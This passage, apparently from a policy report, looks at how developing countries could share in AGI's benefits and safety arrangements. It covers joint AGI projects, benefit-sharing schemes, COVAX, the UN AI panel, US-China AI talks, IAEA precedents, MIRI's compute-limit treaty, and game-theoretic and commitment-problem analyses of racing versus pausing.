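All nine founding countries are rich, and none is in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. Forethought concedes that this is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but argues that a small group can agree quickly and that the likely alternative is American control with no partners. It also argues that democratic leaders who fear being pushed aside by one another will insist on checks. Those checks would help Malawi a little, because an American president who could not use AGI to dominate Canada would also find it harder to dominate Malawi.

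That defence is a persuasive reason to have some coalition, but it doesn't explain why the founders need every guaranteed vote. Intelsat capped newcomers' votes too, but only under its interim agreement. The AGI plan also begins with an interim treaty, with a permanent one due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. At Intelsat, everyone expected the American lead to shrink before the second negotiation. If the AGI project succeeds, the lead will probably have grown, and poor countries will be asking for better terms when they are weakest. This is the commitment problem: a promise is hard to believe when the promiser will later gain by breaking it and nobody can punish them. Developing countries should therefore try to get whatever they want most into the first treaty.

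A single project also concentrates power, which Forethought lists among its main hesitations, along with bureaucracy. A joint project would spread control more widely than an American government project, but less widely than several regulated companies. Today a ministry can switch from one American company to another, or to a Chinese one. If the joint project succeeded in becoming a monopoly, the ministry would have only one supplier at the frontier, and the project would either absorb or forbid the separate model that some middle powers might build.

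If a country thinks a race is likely to produce a system that nobody can control, one slower project with a few checks may be worth the loss of alternatives. Competing suppliers look better if it thinks AGI will be controllable but its owner greedy. The plan tries to protect outsiders from a greedy owner by reserving income for them, so it matters that this income is hard to cancel.

The United States would also have to agree, and it currently shows little interest in international control of AI. Forethought thinks it might join to share costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its chip supplies, or because its allies threatened to withhold chipmaking equipment. Forethought also thinks agreement is more likely if American leaders come to believe that AI could soon improve itself very quickly. The plan is more realistic because it gives the United States most of what it would want anyway,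 but that also makes it less useful to other countries.

### Buying shares instead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a less elaborate form of joint ownership in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). One or more private companies would develop AGI under rules set by a government, and investors around the world could buy shares in them. He thinks this balances inclusiveness and practicality fairly well, especially if AGI arrives soon, because it builds on existing companies, shareholders and property law. He does not claim that it is ideal.

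Buying shares in AI companies could begin without an agreement among nine governments, and several companies could keep competing. A pension fund could spread its money among them and sell in an emergency. But nobody would reserve shares for countries that cannot pay. If a leading company were worth $2 trillion, another assumed figure, Malawi would have to spend about $790 million to buy the 0.039 per cent that Forethought's plan would give it for free.

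Shareholders would also have limited influence over the government that sets the rules. The United States could tax the profits heavily, restrict foreign shareholders or tell a company not to serve their countries. Wide ownership might discourage this, since American savers would also lose money if their government hurt the companies. But this deterrent protects dividends better than access, because cutting off a small country would barely reduce a company's profits.

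The two ideas could work together if somebody else bought the shares for poor countries. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes a scheme in which a group of governments would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. Payments would tend to rise with the success of the companies that were putting people out of work. But the recipients would hold no shares themselves, so they would again depend on the group that paid them.

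### Resources, access or money

The GovAI report distinguishes three kinds of benefit sharing, in which donors share the resources needed to develop AI, access to finished systems, or income. It also discusses why donors might share. Some want poor countries to grow economically, and some want them to be able to run their own technology. Governments that lead in AI may also want to win support for export controls, reward countries that follow safety standards, persuade rivals not to race, or gain customers.

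Self-interest can make a country's help dependable. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data that help their satellites avoid collisions, because a collision would endanger American satellites too. Dennis and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning could apply to sharing AI for cyber defence or for spotting epidemics early. A developing country can probably rely on such help for longer than on help that Washington or Beijing gives in return for a vote at the United Nations.

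Resources, which include computing power, training data, technical knowledge and skilled people, do the most for a country's independence. But one resource is often useless without the others, and skilled people are hard to keep. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there. Donors also worry that others could use shared chips to build dangerous systems or join the race to AGI, so they may insist on monitoring how recipients use the chips, which reduces the independence gained.

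Access to AI is cheaper to provide. Companies can lower their prices in poor countries, governments can subsidise particular uses, and developers can release open models. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month almost everywhere. That is $240 a year, at least a fifth of the average income in a low-income country. Netflix and Microsoft already charge less in poorer countries, although customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price.

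Cheap access does little for people who are offline, and in 2023 only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa used the internet. AI products also work less well in some languages than in others. Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026) cites a Gates Foundation report in which leading speech-recognition systems made errors less than 6 per cent of the time in English and more than 60 per cent in Yoruba. In September 2026, a group of 60 organisations, including frontier AI companies, set a five-year goal of making AI usable for 3.4 billion people in their own languages, according to WAM's *Global organisations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). The goal is voluntary, but any language data the group releases under open licences will stay useful even if the companies lose interest.

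Rented access is the easiest of the three to withdraw, and the American cut-off in June 2026 showed how quickly that can happen. Dennis and colleagues warn that a frontier state could dictate policy by threatening to withdraw access. It could also restrict trade that would have happened anyway, then present a partial relaxation as generosity. A minister should compare any offer with what the country could have bought under normal trade.

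Money is the most flexible benefit because a government can spend it on clinics rather than computers if it prefers. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise now to give away part of any enormous future profits. They might agree because the profits are still hypothetical. OpenAI tried something similar by capping its investors' returns and directing the rest to a non-profit, but by the time of the GovAI report it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract investors. Governments have a poor record too. Rich countries have long had a target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, but only 5 of 31 exceeded it in 2023.

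People also disagree about who should receive the money. A payment to a government may never reach the workers who lost their jobs, while a direct payment to citizens lets foreigners decide how to distribute wealth inside another country. Governments with honest treasuries will reasonably want the money themselves, but their citizens may disagree. A treaty could settle the matter by giving part to the government and part directly to citizens.

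Dennis and colleagues want donors to start with digital infrastructure and with AI built for particular purposes such as farming or health care. Both are low-risk and useful whether or not AGI arrives. They also allow for the possibility that companies will sell AI so widely that sharing schemes prove unnecessary. Many current models have spread this way, but an AGI may not if its owner considers it too valuable or too dangerous to sell.

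### A fund that is still a proposal

The South Centre, a Geneva-based organisation of developing countries, made seven requests in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), delivered at a UN meeting that July. It wants developing countries to control how others use their national data and to share in the gains. It also wants money for infrastructure, partnerships for training, compulsory sharing of technology, support for open-source AI, rules that work together without being identical, and a real part for developing countries in setting standards and safety tests.

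None of the seven would give a country a share in an AI company or an AGI project. Most would improve a country's position with the AI that exists now, and the South Centre is right that access to AI is not inclusion if a country lacks the ability to use it. But if AGI moves most income to the owners of the machines, better training and a seat on a standards committee will not replace that income. The Centre could also call for part ownership with little harm to diplomatic relations.

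In September 2024, a UN advisory body recommended a Global Fund on AI to ensure that every region has at least a minimum ability to adapt and build models. The UN's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) explains that the poorest countries need the fund because returns there are often too low to attract private investors, so aid, philanthropy or taxes have to pay for the first computers. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

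The report's options include bonds that raise money early against donors' future pledges, and debt forgiveness in exchange for spending on AI capacity, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. The finance ministry of a heavily indebted country should prefer debt forgiveness, because it needs no new cash from the lender and a creditor cannot easily reinstate a debt it has cancelled. The ministry should still check that it would have chosen the promised AI spending itself.

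In New Delhi in February 2026, Secretary-General Guterres set a $3 billion target for the fund, which he said was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*. Five months later the South Centre still called the fund "proposed", and no government appears to have paid into it. Investors put $258.7 billion of venture capital into AI in 2025, according to a paper that Gulf News reports.

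Dividing $3 billion among 130 countries would give each about $23 million. That would buy the three servers needed to run a model like Kimi K3 and pay a team of engineers for several years. The fund would be worth having, but it could not compensate any country for the loss of its export industries to AGI.

### What happened to COVAX

Rich countries recently had a chance to share a scarce and vital good, COVID-19 vaccines. In 2020 the World Health Organization, Gavi (a vaccine alliance) and CEPI (a coalition that funds vaccine development) created COVAX to distribute them. Under the plan, rich and poor countries would buy through one pool, donors would pay for 92 of the poorer ones, and each participant would receive enough doses for about 20 per cent of its people before any received more.

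COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021, but it delivered its billionth in mid-January 2022, missing the target by more than half. When it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly 2 billion doses to 146 countries and territories, and Gavi estimates that it prevented at least 2.7 million deaths in the poorer ones.

Many rich countries supported COVAX while signing their own contracts with vaccine manufacturers. These countries had cash ready sooner, and had reserved most of the early supply by the time COVAX raised enough money. COVAX also relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the government kept the doses in the country and did not resume supplies to COVAX until November. Rich countries then donated doses at short notice, often close to expiry, and clinics struggled to use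 them.

India's part in this bears on whether a developing country would be a more reliable host for AGI than a superpower. Its government faced a terrible emergency and put its own citizens first, as European governments had done. The countries at the back of the queue went without, and no government had to be malicious for that to happen.

Unlike vaccines, AI models can be copied for almost nothing and do not expire, which makes them easier to share. But running them takes chips and electricity, which could be very scarce in the first years of AGI. Governments might also withhold the models for security reasons, which hardly arose with vaccines. Delay could do more lasting harm than it does with vaccines. A vaccine that arrives late still protects people who have not yet caught the disease, but a factory that loses its foreign customers to AGI-run competitors may not get them back.

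People who prefer ownership to benefits take COVAX as proof that gifts fail when they matter most. They are mostly right, but a shareholder with 0.039 per cent and no board seat would not have done much better in the queue for vaccines. Neither shares nor a pledge would make a superpower keep a data centre running for Malawi. Providing benefits early could partly solve this problem. Bonds like those in the UN report raise money before donors have paid, and a joint AGI project could similarly give poor countries part of their share in advance, as cash, installed computers and trained engineers, while it still needs their signatures on its treaty.

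## International inspection, limits or a halt

A share in an AGI project would be worthless to a developing country if the project built something that nobody could control. Some scientists and governments therefore want outsiders to inspect the most advanced AI systems, or want states to limit them or stop building them until they are safe. These ideas should appeal to a country that would suffer from an accident but has no say in the risk. But no international body can currently enter an AI company's data centre or order the company to stop a training run.

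In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created two bodies that deal with AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research on AI's risks and benefits each year. They may inform policy but not prescribe it, and their remit excludes military AI. When the Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting, first held in Geneva in July 2026, where governments and other organisations exchange views.

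A ministry without AI specialists can use the Panel's reports as a free second opinion on what suppliers tell it. But the Panel's experts depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. Nobody outside OpenAI can test an unreleased OpenAI model without the company's permission, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves. In September, Secretary-General Guterres welcomed the Panel's first thematic brief and invited outside experts, including staff of the leading AI companies, to take part in its work, according to El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة*. Their help would improve the reports, but the companies would still decide what the Panel saw.

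### What 22 leaders asked for

The leaders of Finland and Norway launched a more ambitious appeal on 21 September 2026, after AI agents had broken into real systems during tests that summer. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union. By the next day, 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Neither superpower signed. Britain, France, Japan and India also stayed out, according to *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (The Jakarta Post, 2026).

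The signatories want companies to let qualified independent evaluators test models before release. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents and to make sure countries in every region have scientific expertise and testing they can trust. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

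None of this is binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds. The statement calls the tests mandatory, but most of the governments that signed it have no frontier developer to regulate. Kenya cannot make an American company test a model before releasing it in California, but it could refuse to let its ministries buy an untested model. That would have some effect if many other buyers did the same.

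Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye, which most lists count as developing countries, signed at the launch, but no low-income country did. Signing requires almost nothing of a government, and the request for expertise in every region could help a poor country even if the new institution is never created. For example, a regional testing centre in Nairobi could check American and Chinese models for several African governments, though someone would have to pay for it. Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, said that governments would have to commit political, diplomatic and financial resources, according to Radio Generation's *Kenya joins 20 nations in demanding stronger AI safeguards* (2026).

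### The superpowers' private channel

Meanwhile, Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel between their countries for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said it would meet by November.

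An incident channel could prevent a war. If an American company's AI agents accidentally got into a Chinese power grid, Washington would need a quick way to persuade Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who wants to know whether the text defines an "incident" and who will staff the channel on each side.

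Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other and employ technical staff to do it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

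The channel is bilateral, so a hospital in Dhaka would get a warning only if one of the superpowers chose to pass it on. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, lists three possible subjects for the November talks: a shared way to grade risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider discussion in which more countries have a voice. Developing countries could reasonably press for a modest version of the third, in which both superpowers copy their incident reports to a UN office within a day or two.

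Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. China's account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is vaguer and has Xi calling for AI to remain under human control. An oral understanding that each side describes differently is better than nothing, but no third country could hold either side to it.

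The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, proposed that the governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the meeting took place or what it produced.

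Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Chan calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". They may be right, but governments were also skeptical of nuclear inspection for years before they accepted it.

### What happened with atomic energy

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented it at the United Nations, proposed that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with uranium mining. The authority would license and inspect the harmless uses. It would also ensure that violators were punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect itself. The United States would stop making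 bombs and give up those it had, but only after the controls were working.

The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first and the controls set up later, and it refused to give up its veto. Both sides had sensible fears. Baruch's timetable would have let foreign inspectors tour Soviet industry while America still had its bombs, and the Soviet timetable would have required America to disarm without knowing whether anybody was cheating. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

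The same quarrel could easily occur over AI. A halt would leave the United States with the best models, so China might demand that America give up some of its lead first. The nuclear precedent also matters to poor countries, because much of the uranium for the first American bombs came from the Belgian Congo. Baruch's authority would have controlled the mine it came from, and the Congolese would have had no say because they were a colony.

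Governments settled for something weaker. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that countries do not divert its materials to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and open all their nuclear material to inspection. Inspectors seal containers, install cameras and compare a country's records with their own measurements. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a bomb.

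In 1991 the world learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at sites that inspectors regularly visited. The IAEA then drew up an additional protocol that lets its inspectors visit more places, but only in countries that accept it. The agency cannot force entry anywhere. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, announced that it was leaving the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

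The system also has looser rules for the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises. They choose which civilian plants to offer for inspection, and their arsenals are off limits. If the IAEA reports a violation to the Security Council, any of the five can veto the response. Developing countries have complained about this unequal treatment for decades, with good reason. They have still gained from the system, because fewer of their neighbours have the bomb than would have it otherwise. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today only nine do.

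### Counting chips instead of uranium

An inspectorate for AI would count chips and the computing operations in each training run. A frontier run is hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps half that in practice. At that rate, it could do about 4.3 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so a run at California's frontier threshold of 10^26 operations would need about 23,000 chips for 100 days. The chips would use tens of megawatts of electricity, which the power company would notice.

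Smaller runs are much easier to hide. A run of 10^24 operations would take only about 230 chips over the same period, which would fit in one large room. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same amount of computation, so a limit that is safe today may be too high in three years. Unlike plutonium, a stolen model can be sent over the internet and copied any number of times. Inspection would work best before a dangerous model existed, and while training one still took a very large data centre.

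Inspectors would also have to distinguish harmless uses of the chips, such as running an existing model for a bank, from training a new model, which may not be harmless, but companies will resist showing outsiders their code. A developing country that wants inspection to succeed could train a few of its own engineers to do this work, since any inspectorate would need staff whom both superpowers might accept.

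### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, states would stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which might take decades. The halt is meant to begin before anyone has an AGI that can automate AI research. People could keep using present-day AI.

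The draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek's R1 model, which took about four times the permitted maximum, and it is a hundredth of California's frontier threshold. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

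To enforce the limits, intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, mandatory reports, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. They would track new chips from the factory. Owners would keep their chips in monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of the checking.

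Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. Running at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach the lower training limit of 10^22 operations and about four years to reach the upper limit of 10^24, so a small owner could not train anything forbidden soon enough for it to be useful.

The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide. Without this ban, better algorithms would gradually make the chip limits useless. But the ban is probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, since researchers can come up with ideas without a data centre. The draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers, who are more likely to speak up in countries where the police do not punish them for it.

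The chip limit matters more to a poor country than it seems to. The two servers that could run a compressed copy of Kimi K3, the large Chinese open model, contain 16 H200 chips, which are about as fast as H100s and would just fit under the limit. The three servers for the full version contain 24, so a ministry using them would have to admit inspectors. That is tolerable if inspections are prompt and free, but a clinic network should not have to wait a year for a permit.

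Adapting models to local needs could mostly continue. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens of Wolof text takes about 4 × 10^20 operations, far below the level at which monitoring starts. But negotiators should check whether the treaty also counts the computation used to train the original model, because then even a small adaptation of a large Chinese or American model could exceed the limit. The rule ought to count only new training, at least for ordinary uses such as translation and health care.

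The United States and China would start as the only members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement. The council could later admit other states with significant power or special leverage over AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this reflects who has power today, and they argue that a small council can change the rules quickly. They expect the two superpowers to attract nearly every other country with security and access to AI infrastructure, and to use economic sanctions where that fails.

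The treaty has to be worldwide to work. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. They believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but concede that the political will is missing. They also acknowledge that it would mean giving up useful AI and could create some openings for authoritarian rule.

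An authoritarian government could use the search for chips as an excuse to raid a newspaper or a university. A small country could ask for a rule that inspectors may examine only computers, and only with an international official present.

### A coalition without the superpowers

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a rival plan that starts with countries that would not build superintelligence themselves. Middle powers would form a coalition that takes effect when its members have at least 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of world population. Members would accept limits on their own AI work and restrict trade with countries that refused to join, raising the penalties over time until those countries were better off joining.

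The population figure gives poor countries a place in the plan that they rarely have elsewhere. Rich countries other than the United States have only about 13 per cent of the world's people, so they cannot start the coalition on their own. The 20 countries that signed the Call for Control at its launch have about 15 per cent of world output but only 6 per cent of its people. Adding India would raise their share of population to almost 24 per cent and bring their share of output close to the threshold. But India did not sign, and it belongs to Pax Silica.

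The penalties would hurt some members much more than others. The United States imported about $136 billion of goods from Vietnam in 2024, equal to more than a quarter of Vietnam's GDP. If Vietnam joined a trade campaign against the United States and Washington retaliated, Vietnamese factories would close long before American AI companies felt any pressure. A coalition that wanted poor members would have to excuse them from the most expensive restrictions or compensate them from a fund that richer members had already paid into. The most effective restrictions, on chipmaking machines and memory chips, are available only to a few rich countries anyway.

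The plan also claims a right of self-defence against a state that persists in developing superintelligence, on the grounds that a system nobody can control would threaten the survival of every country, including those that had no part in building it. But the UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Some lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but it would be hard to show that a particular training run was about to produce a disaster.

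Developing countries should be very wary of this part. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that was under IAEA inspection and claimed self-defence. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. A doctrine that allows states to strike a dangerous data centre is of little use to Kenya, which could not strike one in Texas, but a powerful state could use it to justify striking one in Kenya. Scher and colleagues' plan has a similar danger, since it would let the coalition disrupt superintelligence projects when other pressure failed. At a minimum, the rules should require evidence from inspectors and a decision by several governments before anyone uses force.

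### When a superpower would choose to stop

Both plans eventually need the superpowers to stop. Critics say neither superpower will, because whichever one stopped would lose to the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026) tests this claim with a mathematical game between two states, one of which may be ahead. Each state can either race or pause and put safety first.

In the model, a state can win safely, lose safely to its rival, or suffer a catastrophe along with everyone else. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth less, and 0 if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe is worth −C, where C can be more than 1 because human extinction may be much worse than victory is good. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and pausing carries none.

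Suppose, as a simplification, that the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and a state that races while its rival pauses has a 90 per cent chance of winning. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win later, worth 0.5. If one secretly races, its expected value is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.9 × 0.15 × C, or 0.765 − 0.135C, where C is how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of victory. This is below 0.5 when C is more than about 2. A government that thinks a catastrophe would be at least twice as bad as victory would be good should therefore keep its promise to pause, as long as its rival does.

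Pausing alone is much harder to justify. A state that pauses while its rival races has an expected payoff of 0.1 − 0.135C, compared with 0.425 − 0.15C if it races too. Pausing is better only if C is more than about 22, because the rival's racing creates nearly all of the danger whatever the first state does.

| Cost of a catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of winning | What two equal rivals would do |
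|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Both race |
| Between 2 and 22 | Both pause if each trusts the other to pause; otherwise both race |
| More than 22 | Each pauses, whatever the other does |

The numbers depend on the assumptions, but the paper finds the same three situations, which it calls Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. It adds a fourth, Subversion, for unequal rivals. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the other state races because it sees a chance to overtake. An American government worried about this would want inspectors in China before agreeing to anything.

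Most of the hope lies in the middle row, where a treaty would be in both superpowers' interest if each could verify by inspection, rather than trust, that the other had stopped. Sharing the gains would also help. In the simplified example, if the loser could count on 30 per cent of the value of winning, the point at which a mutual pause made sense would fall from about 2 to about 1.1. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also makes a pause more attractive in the paper's model, since neither side can be confident that racing would be worthwhile.

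The weak point is what leaders believe about C. The paper concedes that the room for a moratorium looks limited today but argues that fear is growing. It cites polls and public warnings, such as a 2023 letter in which more than 30,000 people asked for a six-month pause. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of a vastly smarter superintelligence, and Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a ban, according to VOA. But Trump calls the technology "almost completely good". Meta is still building AI, and polls and essays are weak evidence of what a president would do.

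The 15 per cent risk is uncertain too. The paper bases it on surveys of researchers, whose median forecast for extinction alone is often nearer 5 per cent. A smaller risk would require a higher C before a pause made sense. The model also leaves out every country except the two racers. If a catastrophe killed everyone in Malawi, the loss would count only as far as Washington or Beijing cared about it. Malawi cannot win the race, so it can gain at most a share of the winner's benefits. It therefore has reason to want a pause well before either superpower does.

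### What poor countries would give up

A halt would deny poor countries whatever good AGI might have done for them. Nearly five million children under five die each year, most of them in low- and middle-income countries. If AGI would have halved that number by helping to develop medicines and organise health care, a ten-year halt would lead to about 25 million more child deaths. That would be a terrible loss, and people who want a halt should admit it.

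But 25 million is about 0.3 per cent of the people alive. If a halt reduced the risk of human extinction by more than 0.3 percentage points, it would on average save more living people than would die because of it. A 30-year halt would need to reduce the risk by about 0.9 points. Those who put the danger at 10 per cent will find this an easy choice, but a minister who thinks extinction is a fantasy will not. The calculation assumes that AGI's owner would share its benefits with poor countries, which is far from certain. If the owner did not, a halt would deprive those countries of much less.

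A halt would also give exporters more time. Garment factories and call centres would face competition from present-day AI but not from AGI, and governments could use that time to train people and put existing models into clinics and schools. The treaty should explicitly protect the use of existing models by guaranteeing sales of permitted chips to countries that obey the rules. Otherwise, a halt could leave rich countries with plenty of computing power and keep other countries short of it.

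A state with no frontier programme would have little reason to break MIRI's limits and would probably join when asked, so sanctions are a smaller danger to it than they appear. The risk is that it is falsely accused, or that a superpower uses the treaty as a pretext in another dispute. A poor country cannot wait two years for a tribunal while its banks are cut off, so it should ask for a quick hearing before any penalty starts and an exemption for food and medicine.

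Inspection might constrain powerful states more effectively in AI than it has in nuclear weapons. Most of the world's new AI computing capacity goes to the United States and China, so an inspectorate that exempted them would have very little to inspect. Under MIRI's plan, they would also have strong reason to watch each other closely. But the original Council would have no other members to object if the two agreed to raise the limits or restart development together.

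The IAEA is a modest precedent for including more countries. Its 35-member board has members from every region, and its inspectors come from many nations. An AI treaty could give Africa, Latin America and South Asia a seat each on the Council, let inspectors from those regions work in American and Chinese data centres, and require more than the superpowers' two votes to lift the halt. Washington and Beijing would probably resist the voting rule, but they would give up very little by allowing, for example, an inspector from Ghana to work at a data centre in Texas.

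## Would a dominant state keep its promises to weaker ones?

Free shares in an AGI project, membership of an American coalition and a seat on an inspection council all depend on promises that a superpower makes now and would have to keep later, when it might be far stronger. Political scientists have studied such promises for decades, mainly to explain why states go to war. Their work helps a minister judge how likely a promise is to be kept without having to decide whether the people making it are honest.

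### Why an honest promise can fail

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments on the verge of it should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two main reasons why they sometimes fail. Leaders may misjudge each other because they bluff about their strength to get a better deal. Or they may agree about who is stronger and still face the commitment problem, because no authority can hold either of them to the deal.

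A simplified example, based on the model in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), shows how this leads to war. Two states share benefits worth 100 a year. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would permanently destroy a fifth of the benefits and give the rest to the winner. Fighting now is therefore worth half of 80, or 40 a year, to each state.

Now suppose one state is growing stronger and will soon have a 90 per cent chance of winning. It could then get 72 a year on average by fighting, so it will insist on at least 72 and leave its rival at most 28. If the rival cares about the long run, it does better to fight now for 40. If the rising state's chance of winning grew only to 70 per cent, it would insist on 56, and the rival would accept 44 rather than fight. With these costs of war, such a rival will fight if the rising state's chance of winning is set to grow by more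 than 25 percentage points.

The rising state would like to promise that it will never ask for more than half. The promise may be sincere, but both governments know that the rising state could later demand 72 and get it. Fearon stresses that neither side in his model is especially greedy or unsure of the other's motives. The declining state attacks because it fears the terms it would later have to accept in peacetime, even if it never expects an invasion.

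Part of Powell's reasoning still applies to Malawi, even though Malawi cannot threaten to fight the United States. A state can credibly promise others at most the share it could not secure without their consent. If the United States could secure only 60 percent of what is being divided by itself, because it needed foreign minerals, factories and customers, other countries could believe a promise of up to 40 percent. If AGI let it secure 98 percent by itself, they could count on only 2 percent.

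People usually keep promises because they expect to deal with each other again. Fearon uses two gunslingers to show when that fails. Each would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. If one breaks a promise not to shoot, the other is dead and cannot retaliate, so the prospect of future dealings protects neither of them. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would be in a similar position to the shooter, because it would not need anyone's co-operation afterwards.

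This theory can identify fragile promises but cannot predict which ones will break. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that chance plays a large part in whether a particular war starts. Broken promises are probably similar, since a superpower that could profit from breaking one may be too busy or too decent to do it.

A concession can also give the stronger state the power to demand more. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to extract further concessions, and the two countries fought a damaging war. A government that gives one AI supplier control of its payment system or national records runs a milder version of this risk, because it will have less bargaining power when the contract ends.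 Powell explains that small concessions are safer than large ones because a small shift in power leaves room to renegotiate. A country could therefore hand over access, data or minerals in stages and insist on payment for each stage before starting the next.

### When the winner ties its own hands

Powerful states have sometimes treated weaker ones better than these numbers suggest. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) studies whether the winners of great wars dominate other states, withdraw, or build an order that the others accept. He finds that leading states tried harder to build such an order in 1815, 1919 and above all 1945. Between 1944 and 1951, the United States led the creation of the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and NATO, and signed a security treaty with Japan. All of these put some limits on what it could do.

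Ikenberry emphasises how long the order lasts, although people often summarise the idea as "consent is cheaper than force". The winner gives up some immediate gains, and in exchange other states commit themselves to arrangements that will favour it for decades. They agree because they fear that the winner will dominate or abandon them, and common institutions make both less likely. Ikenberry compares a well-developed order of this kind to a constitution, under which losing an election does not mean losing everything.

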